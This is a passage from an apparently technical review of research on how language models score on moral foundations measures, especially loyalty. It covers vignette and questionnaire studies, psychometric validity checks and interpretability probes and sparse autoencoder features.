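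Kirgis also used FrameAxis to analyse the one-sentence justifications that models gave with their ratings. FrameAxis starts from a dictionary of virtue and vice words for each foundation and represents every word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Subtracting the average vice word from the average virtue word gives an axis, which for loyalty runs from betrayal to loyalty. The method then scores each word in a justification by how closely it aligns with the axis. Kirgis averaged the squared distance of these scores from a baseline, so strong words about betrayal count as much as strong words about loyalty.

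The xAI models used less care and fairness language than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Kirgis found that the differences between developers resembled those in the ratings. This is weak evidence that the models "rely on" different foundations, because any justification will echo the vignette, and a sentence written after the rating may not describe what produced the rating. Kirgis compared developers only with one another, so his analysis can't answer the other question about loyalty, which is whether models write about it more than people do.

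### Default answers and political role-play

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found nearly the opposite using statements instead of vignettes. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an uncensored version of Vicuna the agreement items from the 2009 study by Graham and colleagues, and pooled the answers. Without political instructions, the models agreed more strongly than both liberals and conservatives on every foundation. On loyalty, they scored 0.95 points above liberals and 0.66 above conservatives.

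There are good reasons to doubt those levels. The four loyalty statements measured loyalty poorly in people. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe a 1–6 scale, but the prompt they print offers 0–5. If they recoded the models' answers to 1–6 but left the human data on 0–5, the models' true loyalty scores would be slightly below liberals' and further below conservatives'. They also raise the possibility that models tend to agree with whatever statement they receive.

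A second set of prompts had the models answer as a liberal or a conservative, and a third gave them a detailed persona, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa. The difference between the liberal and conservative scores is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because subtracting one from the other cancels any constant error in the scale. The table shows conservative minus liberal scores, calculated from the differences that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report.

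| Foundation | People in 2009 | Models told the ideology | Models given a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Purity | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.57 |

The models greatly exaggerated the political divide on the binding foundations and understated it on care and fairness. On loyalty, their gap was about three times the human one when the prompt named an ideology and more than five times when it used personas. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues call the persona results a form of stereotyping. The models' default answers were closer to their portrayal of a conservative than of a liberal, which does not fit well with a general liberal slant.

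Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested the link in the other direction, from moral foundations to politics. They told 12 models, including GPT-5.2, to endorse or reject the MFQ items for one foundation, and then gave them the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic axis and a social one. Endorsing rather than rejecting the loyalty items moved the models an average of 5.36 points toward social authoritarianism. Endorsing the care items moved them 5.76 points to the economic left and 3.67 toward social libertarianism. Language models have evidently learned which moral concerns go with which politics. This helps them play a partisan but reveals little about their own default profile.

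### The same questions in other languages and cultures

Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo in eight languages, 100 times in each. The questionnaires were official translations, and the instructions were machine translations checked by native speakers. Scores on all six foundations changed with the language, by different amounts in different models. The models therefore did not express the same English-speaking morality in every language, which could have happened if English dominates their training data. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.81 on loyalty across English, French, Spanish and Russian, and 3.24 across Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. GPT-4o-mini's averages for the same two groups were much closer, at 3.67 and 3.60.

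Aksoy reports tiny p-values but calculates them by counting a model's repeated answers as separate respondents. Even if the differences between languages are real, they don't show that a model has picked up the morality of a language's speakers. Showing that would require the model's scores to match those of people who answered in the same language.

Aksoy made that comparison for six languages, using 100 people per language from the data of Atari and colleagues. Averaged over the languages, the loyalty scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly from people's. The scores of Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo did, and their averages were well below those of the GPT models. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over languages, and both GPT models deviated substantially from people in Japanese.

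Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the respondent's country instead of the language. He asked six open models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, with 50 samples for each combination. People in these countries differed most on authority, loyalty and purity, and the two models whose results he plots, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, did not reproduce this pattern. With Mistral 7B, changing the country made a significant difference on only 2 of the 36 items. Münker concludes that models flatten moral diversity, although Qwen2.5 7B's answers varied by country on 34 items and were also the closest to people's answers overall.

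Some of his distance figures are larger than 4, the largest possible difference between two averages on a scale from 1 to 5, so they cannot be ordinary gaps per item. The paper also lists two of the MFQ-2's scales as fairness and liberty, but they are equality and proportionality.

Describing the respondent in the prompt can bring models' answers closer to people's, at least when comparing averages. Andersen and Dichas told models to answer as an adult Norwegian on a web panel and gave them some background about Norwegian society. The three models that had passed the attention check moved 44 to 77 percent closer to the Norwegian average, using a measure of distance that gives less weight to differences in directions where people vary a lot.

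### What newer models do

No published study appears to repeat Kirgis's severity ratings on frontier models released in 2026. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) also used vignettes, with models from six platforms, but its library record dates from December 2025, before those models were released. Other studies from 2026 cover newer models with different methods.

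The closest study is by Wasson and colleagues, who between January and April 2026 gave GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 pairs of vignettes from the same collection and asked which act was morally worse. The pairs covered all 21 combinations of seven principles: physical harm and emotional harm (which together make up care), fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each combination was repeated at six levels of severity and in both orders. Averaged over all comparisons, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Llama 4's answers did not form a consistent ranking.

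Most people in an earlier experiment also put physical harm first and loyalty last, so this result does not show that models undervalue loyalty. The ranking may reflect the severity of the vignettes instead, because people had rated the physical-harm vignettes as more severe than the loyalty vignettes at every level. The averages also misrepresented the individual choices. Only 36 of the 60 sets of 21 choices fitted any single ranking, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the overall ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

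Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, given one act by each, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Loyalty acts averaged 1009, above care at 994 and sanctity at 972. The 229 acts include both good deeds and wrongs, so a foundation can average high because its good deeds are impressive or because its wrongs are mild. Loyalty's higher average could therefore reflect lenient judgments of disloyalty rather than a high regard for loyalty.

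Andersen and Dichas provide the only direct comparison with people, and it covers small open models. On the Norwegian MFQ, Gemma 4 scored about 6 points above the human average on both care and fairness, out of 36, and close to the average on loyalty, authority and purity. Qwen3-14B also scored above people on care and fairness, but it differed most clearly on purity, where it scored 26.7 and people averaged 20.0.

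Set side by side, the studies that compare models with people suggest that the low loyalty scores depend heavily on the instrument.

| Study | Instrument | Loyalty compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis | Vignettes | Less severe, with the largest gap of any foundation |
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues | Agreement items from 2009 | Higher than liberals and conservatives, though the scale is in doubt |
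| Aksoy | MFQ-2 in six languages | No significant difference for two GPT models, lower for two open models |
| Andersen and Dichas | Norwegian MFQ | Gemma 4 close to the human average |

The studies also used different models, so they don't allow a clean comparison of the instruments. That would require giving all the instruments to the same models in the same month.

### Why are the loyalty ratings low?

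Kirgis hypothesizes that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, a value that developers train for directly. Research on whistleblowing gives this some support. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), most models agreed with people that disclosure is better than silence, but they rated the motives involved as 1.13 points more altruistic and 0.91 points less self-interested than people did. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that four frontier models also rated a whistleblower who spoke up as more altruistic than people did. A model in the same study rated a whistleblower who stayed silent below the human average on every motive, good and bad, so the higher altruism ratings were not a sign of generally kinder ratings.

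If a model classifies a whistleblower as public-spirited and people consider the same person a traitor, the model will probably rate the betrayal as less wrong than people do. But whistleblowers usually expose something harmful, so models may be responding to the prevention of harm rather than to honesty.

The loyalty vignettes allow a better test of whether honesty training causes the low ratings, because only some of them involve revealing a truth. In one that does, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In one that doesn't, an ambassador jokes about the stupidity of his compatriots. If honesty training is the cause, models should differ from people much more on the first kind of vignette than on the second. Kirgis has ratings for each vignette but did not make this comparison, and says the hypothesis needs further work.

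New items could separate loyalty from honesty more fully. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes scenarios that set the two directly against each other, such as covering up a friend's mistake at work. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies how serious a crime is and how close the witness is to the offender. Adding a disloyal act that involves no disclosure would show how much of the gap remains when honesty is not at stake. Running the same items on a model before and after post-training would show whether that stage creates the gap.

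Another explanation is that a model has no nation, family or team to be loyal to. If so, scores should be lowest on the questionnaires, which ask about the respondent's own country, and normal on the vignettes, which ask about other people. The results so far lean toward the opposite pattern. A weaker version may still hold, because many people who rate an insult to Americans are American themselves and have a stake in the group that a model lacks. Researchers could check by changing the nationality in the vignette, as the Polish team did, and testing whether human ratings change while the models' ratings don't. However, *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* warns that reworded loyalty items may measure how much respondents like the group named in them.

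It is also possible that models reserve high ratings for acts with a visible victim. This would explain more of Kirgis's results than honesty does, including the harsher ratings for care violations, the milder ones for authority violations and the zeros for breaches of social norms. Sanctity is harder to explain this way, because having sex with a frozen chicken harms nobody, yet the newer models that Wasson and colleagues tested ranked sanctity violations second or third worst overall. Loyalty vignettes may have neither an obvious victim nor anything disgusting in them.

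That explanation would also fit the difference between the questionnaire and vignette results. A model can endorse a general questionnaire item saying that loyalty is a virtue, and still rate an employee's joke in a vignette as only slightly wrong.

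## Checking whether a model's scores mean what a person's scores mean

The explanations for low loyalty ratings all assume that a model's loyalty score reflects how it treats loyalty. Psychologists tested that assumption for people before relying on the questionnaires, but their results don't automatically carry over to language models. A model's score has construct validity only if it passes similar checks.

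| Check | What researchers do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeat or reword questions, or reorder the answer options | Answers change although the meaning has not |
| Internal consistency | Correlate the items within a scale | Answers to different loyalty items are unrelated |
| Factor structure | Look for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together | Items group by something other than the foundations |
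| Agreement between tests | Compare scores on two tests of the same trait | Respondents who score high on one do not score high on the other |
| Measurement invariance | Fit the same factor model to people and language models | Equal concern for loyalty produces different answers |

### Stability under repeats and rewording

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the MFQ and two questionnaires about prejudice, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. The models ranged from a very small version of Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put each item in a separate prompt, and each model answered the questionnaires five times at its default temperature.

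Jung and colleagues then changed the prompts in three ways that should not affect the answers. They had GPT-5 reword the items and two researchers correct its wording, listed the answer options in reverse order, and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. The table shows the share of MFQ answers that stayed exactly the same, with averages calculated from the published figures for each model.

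| Change | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.41 (Gemma 3 12B) | 0.63 | 0.85 (Centaur) |
| Options in reverse order | 0.40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.58 | 0.72 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Question mark for colon | 0.61 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.88 | 0.97 (three models) |

To test rewording, Jung and colleagues compared the models with 144 people who answered both versions of the questions. Most models were about as consistent as people. Reversing the answer options caused more concern, because earlier research found that it makes little difference to people. A model that always picked the second-to-last option would go from "moderately agree" to "moderately disagree" when the order was reversed. Jung and colleagues judge the overall reliability of the three tests to be moderate.

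Exact matches are a strict measure, because a small step along the scale counts as much as a complete reversal. They are also affected by random variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 67 percent of its answers when the punctuation changed and 62 percent when the options were reversed, so the order of the options explains little of its inconsistency. Llama 3.1 70B kept 92 percent and 72 percent, which points to an effect of order.

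Random variation matters less when researchers average many items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models three items twice in identical prompts, and only 70.5 percent of the paired answers matched. Each model's average over another 35 items, which appeared in more than one questionnaire, was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two administrations. An MFQ scale has six items, so its stability probably falls between that of a single answer and that of a 35-item average.

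### When answers should change and when they should not

Scores should stay stable when an item is reworded only if its meaning stays the same. A model that ignores the item's details will also be unaffected by rewording, so it will look reliable.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested for this by making small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies, some from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and wrote a second version of each. In one pair, someone cuts off an elder's beard either "to shame him" or "to shave him". In the United States, 374 people rated one version or the other on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that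 Llama model trained on human answers from psychology experiments.

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all scenarios, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 for the new ones.

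The high correlation for the original scenarios shows only that models can tell good deeds from bad ones. Sixteen of the scenarios describe good deeds, which people rated between 2.4 and 3.4, and 14 describe wrongs, which people rated between −3.5 and −2.0. A respondent who gave every good deed a 4 and every wrong a −4 would correlate with people at 0.99.

The drop is better evidence of a difference between models and people, although some of the new scenarios are bizarre. In one, someone closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. The prompt did include a warning that strange wording was not an error. All four models are also old, and newer ones may interpret the scenarios more accurately.

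Irrelevant context is another test of stability, and it is especially important for agents because their prompts often contain a lot of material unrelated to the decision. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. One text might describe a picnic, and another a foul smell. The researchers placed the texts before moral questions that they gave to GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

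In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, the texts shifted the probability of choosing a given option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the better choice by up to 30 points, but by at most 9 points compared with neutral texts. Much of the largest shift therefore came from adding any unrelated text. Mood mattered more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling an act wrong was 53 points higher after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one.

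Irrelevant context had consistently smaller effects on GPT-4.1, so the effects may be weaker still in the best current models. Telling the small models to ignore it did not reliably help. Earlier experiments suggest that smells and noise influence how people behave too, so this sensitivity makes a model's scores less reliable but does not make the model unlike a person.

Shaw and colleagues also tested whether the texts changed the moral foundations models mentioned when explaining their verdicts on 250 Reddit dilemmas. The probabilities of some verdicts shifted by up to 28 points, but an automatic classifier detected no significant change in the foundations mentioned. This bears on the loyalty puzzle because it suggests a model's verdicts can change while its moral vocabulary stays the same, though the classifier may have missed subtle changes.

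The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes research by Simmons in which models adapted their moral arguments to the political identity mentioned in the prompt.

### How agreement bias can make a scale look reliable

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It can give a scale excellent internal consistency even when the scale measures only this tendency.

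Suppose that a group of models has no particular attitude to loyalty, but some of the models agree with statements more readily than others. Their answers to any two items will then be correlated. If each of those correlations is 0.40, the standardized version of Cronbach's alpha for a six-item scale is:

α = (6 × 0.40) / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 0.80

The loyalty scale's alpha would be 0.80, well above the usual threshold of 0.70. But the scale would also correlate at 0.80 with the care scale, or with any other six items. Correcting that correlation for measurement noise, as with the Norwegian data, gives 0.80 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 1. All five scales would be measuring the same tendency to agree, but a researcher who looked only at alpha would conclude that they measured five foundations well.

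Reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait, can expose the problem. An example on a loyalty scale is "People owe nothing special to their own group." If three of the six items were reverse-keyed, the same models would produce an alpha of −0.80. The MFQ has no reverse-keyed items. The vignettes have a similar weakness. They all describe violations, so a general tendency to rate harshly would raise the scores on every foundation.

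There is good evidence that this happens in practice. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models and found that response bias influenced answers more than the traits did (*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*). They could predict a test's apparent reliability almost entirely from the share of its items on which the trait and the bias push answers in opposite directions. They did not use moral questionnaires, but the MFQ may well have the same problem because it lacks reverse-keyed items.

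*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is more favourable to such tests and concludes that models have coherent and relatively stable psychological profiles. The two results are compatible, because a stable habit of agreeing would also produce a stable profile. The paper leaves open whether the profiles are valid.

### Do the binding and individualizing factors appear?

Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because it needs a sample of respondents, and nobody has established what a proper sample of language models would be. They cite two studies of personality tests in which models' answers formed arbitrary factors that did not match those found in people's answers.

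Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and well-being to 50 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model. In a principal component analysis of these scores, the first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance and the second only 12.0 percent. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.50 in absolute value, even though these questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure.

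They call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" and think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. To test this, they had three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rate 300 items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (standardized coefficient 0.23), and items that would make a respondent look good tended to correlate negatively (−0.41). Together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22 percent of the differences between items in how they correlated with the component.

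The interpretation still suggests a problem for moral questionnaires. A respondent who agrees with "I am proud of my country's history" is claiming a feeling. A model that avoids such claims would get a lower loyalty score even if it condemned disloyalty as strongly as people do.

For the MFQ alone, the factor analysis kept two dimensions instead of five. Plisiecki and colleagues do not identify these dimensions, which might be binding and individualizing. The larger one accounted for 71 percent of the variance the two captured together. It could be a binding factor, since 18 of the 30 scored items concern loyalty, authority or purity, but it could equally be a tendency to agree.

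The analysis also had little chance of finding five factors. Only 34 models answered every item, and the 32 items apparently included the two attention checks. The researchers kept a factor only if it explained more variance than a factor usually would in random data of the same size. With so few respondents, random data can contain large factors by chance, so weaker factors are easy to miss.

The results from Costa and colleagues and from Kirgis don't settle the question either, because they conflict on whether care and fairness go together and they come from too few independent models.

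### Agreement between two tests

Jung and colleagues also checked whether scores on different tests were related as one would expect from human studies. Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. Authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues take these results as evidence of validity.

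All three correlations are in the expected direction, but they come from only 17 models. The 95 percent interval for the correlation between authority and benevolent sexism runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.76, and the other two intervals also include zero. Agreement bias could have contributed to that positive correlation, but it can't explain the negative one between fairness and hostile sexism, because it would push both scores in the same direction.

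*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tests moral foundations more directly by comparing models' answers on the MFQ with their answers on the vignettes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave valid results, while Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not. Later papers describe the findings in incompatible ways. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the study as finding "moral hypocrisy", meaning a gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments. Jung and colleagues cite it as finding reasonable validity but low reliability.

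The study's abstract, which co-author Araujo (2025) reproduces on a blog, supports the first description. Both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument compared with people, but the values they endorsed on the MFQ contradicted their ratings of concrete violations. Reliability was therefore acceptable and agreement between the two tests was poor, which is nearly the reverse of Jung and colleagues' summary.

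"Hypocrisy" is a strong word for this mismatch, because people's MFQ scores also predict their ratings of the matching vignettes only moderately. A mismatch counts against a model only if it is larger than the usual human one. Two models are too few to show whether models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on the other, and both are several generations old. Still, such a mismatch could help explain why models look less loyal on vignettes than on questionnaires.

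### The missing invariance test

A model could pass all the other checks and still fail measurement invariance. For example, suppose a model cares about loyalty as much as a person does, and gives the same answers to five of the six loyalty items on the MFQ. On the item about national pride, the person answers 4 and the model answers 0 because it has no country. The model's average is then 0.67 points lower on the 0–5 scale. Someone comparing the averages would conclude that the model cares less about loyalty, even though the whole difference comes from one unsuitable item.

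Neither Jung and colleagues nor Plisiecki and colleagues tested invariance between models and people. That test would first require enough models to establish a factor structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also cites Abdurahman and colleagues' finding that models' answers vary little and have a weak "nomological structure", meaning that scores don't relate to other measures as the theory predicts.

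Some indirect evidence suggests that invariance would fail. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas in which they varied the consequences, emotional content or relationships. Nearly all the models changed their judgments, but the variations that affected them most were not the ones that affected people most. If mentioning a friend changes a person's rating more than a model's, the same vignette measures loyalty differently in each.

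### Can a test be useful without the human structure?

A test can predict a model's behaviour even if its scores do not have the same structure in models as in people. A credit score, for example, helps a bank predict who will repay a loan, even though it does not correspond to any single personality trait. A loyalty score could help a company choose between agents in the same way.

Jung and colleagues compared models' sexism scores on questionnaires with the reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and their racism scores with the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users. Models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in these tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire items trigger safety training that the subtler tasks do not.

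Sixteen of the models gave advice on moral dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured each foundation. The correlations between the models' MFQ scores and their advice were negative or weakly positive for all five foundations.

The advice task also has weaknesses, at least for loyalty. Fourteen of the 16 models favoured loyalty in 32 to 40 percent of cases, so these hardly differed and the correlation depends heavily on the other two. The scoring is also debatable. In the published example, an employee has to decide whether to report a colleague's poor work to their manager, and keeping quiet counts as disloyal, though many people would consider it loyal to the colleague. The study gives no reason to think the MFQ predicts a model's advice, but a better test of behaviour might still find a connection.

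Anyone who uses prediction to show what a score means has to specify the behaviour in advance and show that people agree on how to score it. The score should predict behaviour in agents that were not used to develop the test, and do so better than simpler information such as the developer's name or the agent's general tendency to agree. It should also predict behaviour when the prompt contains the kind of unrelated material found in actual use.

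The test also needs about 85 independent cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5 percent significance level. It is hard to get that many separately trained models but practical to configure that many agents, provided the claim is limited to agents built on the models in the study. Even then, a successful test would show only which agents are more likely to behave in a certain way. Comparing their loyalty with that of people would still require measurement invariance.

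## Looking for the foundations inside the model

A loyalty score could predict an agent's behaviour without showing how the model arrives at its answers. The model might distinguish betrayal from other wrongs, or it might respond only to something general, such as harsh wording. Researchers can investigate this in open models because they can read and change the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

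### Probes, features and steering

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which is 2,048 numbers long in one small model discussed below. Probes, features and steering all treat a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, and treat a hidden state further along that direction as containing more of the concept.

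*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes as classifiers that predict a property of the input from the model's representations. For a single concept, the probe calculates

score = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A researcher collects hidden states for sentences about betrayal and for neutral sentences, then fits w and b so that the score is positive for the first group and negative for the second. With 2,048 weights, a probe can separate almost any 64 training sentences perfectly, however they are labelled, so only its accuracy on new sentences counts. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains something that differs between the two groups. It does not show what that difference is, or whether the model uses it.

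Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) demonstrate the second problem well in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. In each of 14 models, they identified ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that strongly influence moral verdicts. A classifier using the output of these heads correctly identified which of five standards applied to a phrase (moral, prudential, etiquette, aesthetic or epistemic) in 83 percent of cases, but it did equally well using ten heads chosen at random. Information can therefore be easy to read from parts of a model that have little influence on its answer.

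A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of directions, called features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active for any token. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts in advance, but they must work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Several meanings may fit the same texts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of a feature that separates reasoning from other text only because it responds to the word "wait". The features also leave out any information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

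Steering changes the hidden state while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction, often the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of texts, and α sets the strength. A change in the answers shows that adding v is enough to influence them, but not that the model relies on v without this intervention. Adding a large vector in almost any direction can also disrupt a model, so a convincing experiment compares v with random directions of the same length and checks that unrelated answers stay the same. Removing v instead of adding it tests whether the model needs it.

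### How closely the representations match human labels

The largest study of the foundations inside models is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Yu, Yi and colleagues. It covers seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 per foundation, and human experts reviewed the new ones. As a control, they added about 200 vignettes describing breaches of ordinary social norms. At every layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for the social-norm vignettes from the average for each foundation to get one direction per foundation.

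They then tested these directions on Reddit comments that people had labelled for moral foundations. If the loyalty direction captures what people mean by loyalty, comments labelled as loyalty should lie further along it than comments from a non-moral baseline. This pattern held in all seven base models at the best layer for each foundation.

The separation was small, however. For loyalty, the median AUC across the base models was 0.56, so in a random pair of one loyalty comment and one baseline comment, the loyalty comment would lie further along the direction 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authority had the highest median, at 0.61. These figures are somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues chose each layer by how well it separated these same comments. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the directions pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations.

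The comments differ a lot from one-sentence vignettes, so even a weak match suggests that the directions capture more than the vignettes' style. But the paper overstates this result when it describes the models' moral geometry as equivalent to human judgment. The loyalty direction may also partly reflect tone, because the loyalty vignettes had more positive automatic sentiment scores than the vignettes in any other category.

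The directions already exist in base models, so training on ordinary text is enough to produce them. Post-training then made care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B.

The relations between the foundations do not follow the individualizing/binding division. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the foundations are distinct directions, and that this supports moral pluralism over the theory that all moral judgment is about harm. The evidence for pluralism is weak. Vignettes about traitors and vignettes about contaminated food differ in subject, so a model would represent them differently even if its moral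 judgments depended only on harm.

### Is it authority, or a transit authority?

To find out what the directions consist of, Yu and colleagues took the ten autoencoder features closest to each direction, at every fourth layer of four models. GPT-5.1 read the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, described what the texts had in common, and assigned the feature a foundation if it found strong evidence for one. Five human reviewers checked the results and corrected about 8 percent of them.

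The published tables list 68 features, with 32 assigned to care, 28 to authority, four each to fairness and sanctity, and none to loyalty. Some of the assignments are convincing, but many are not.

| Assigned to | What the feature responds to, according to its label | Example text |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Condemnation of bullying and abuse | Anti-bullying policies |
| Care | Care in following procedures, for learning or safe training | "quality of care", then protective gear for gymnasts |
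| Authority | Moral or legal limits on rules | People in authority should serve others |
| Authority | Founding principles and institutional milestones | A planning manager at the Utah Transit Authority |
| Authority | Assistants and their job titles | An assistant professor |
| Fairness | The quality of scientific evidence | Advice on screening adults for obesity |
| Sanctity | Health, immunity and freedom from disease | A drug's metabolism and half-life |

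The transit authority and "quality of care" examples use "authority" and "care" in a non-moral sense. Authority in the moral sense is about obeying or defying a superior, which a bus company's name doesn't involve. But one trimmed example can't establish what a feature responds to, and the label for the transit-authority feature doesn't mention the word "authority".

Confusion between a moral concern and a related topic appears to be more common than confusion between word senses. Most of the authority features concern governments, institutions, officials or procedures. These have authority, but a text can mention them without making a moral point. Many of the care features concern suffering or cruelty, but others cover nutrition, medical information or early childhood. The paper also classifies one feature inconsistently, citing it in the text as a care feature that tracks emotional distress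 but listing it in the table under authority, with the label "organizational management".

The search found no loyalty features, but the models may still have some. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to searching only 50,000 web documents, which is plausible because betrayal is a rarer subject than health or government. For now, nobody can use the features that were found to examine how the models handle loyalty.

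Liga and colleagues measured how much a supposedly moral feature can depend on a single word. They first found features that separated neutral prompts from moral ones, which ended in "is morally". When they tested these features on new phrases, the features were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for real moral questions. In all 14 autoencoders, the features' average activity on such non-moral phrases was at least 70 percent of their activity on moral ones. When the researchers dropped "morally" from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its earlier level. The vignettes in the other study don't end in a cue word like this, so its features may be better, but that study included no comparable test.

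*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a simple check: it takes the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and calculates what share of them are the same word. This would catch a feature that responds only to "authority", but not one that responds to government in general. A better test would use three kinds of sentence: a soldier defies his captain's authority, a commuter writes to the transit authority, and a soldier ignores his captain's order. A feature for the moral concern should be active for the first and third, while one that responds to the word would be active for the first and second.

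### Why the test for two clusters could not succeed

Reblitz-Richardson instead studied the relations between foundations by comparing the six classifiers mentioned earlier, which are linear probes. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one with moral content and the other neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. The probes classified the held-out sentences almost perfectly, but there were only 16 per foundation.

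The weights of each probe define a direction, and the cosine between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between pairs of foundations was 0.26 at a middle layer. For six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), it was 0.013. The foundations' directions are therefore somewhat similar, but they are not a single "moral" direction.

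The foundations' directions may have something other than morality in common. Reblitz-Richardson points out that moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and did not test for this. The comparison is also a weak test, because tense and topic have no obvious connection, whereas care and loyalty are both kinds of moral concern. Six emotions, or six kinds of practical advice, would make a fairer comparison. If their directions also had an average cosine near 0.26, the figure would be little evidence of anything specific to morality.

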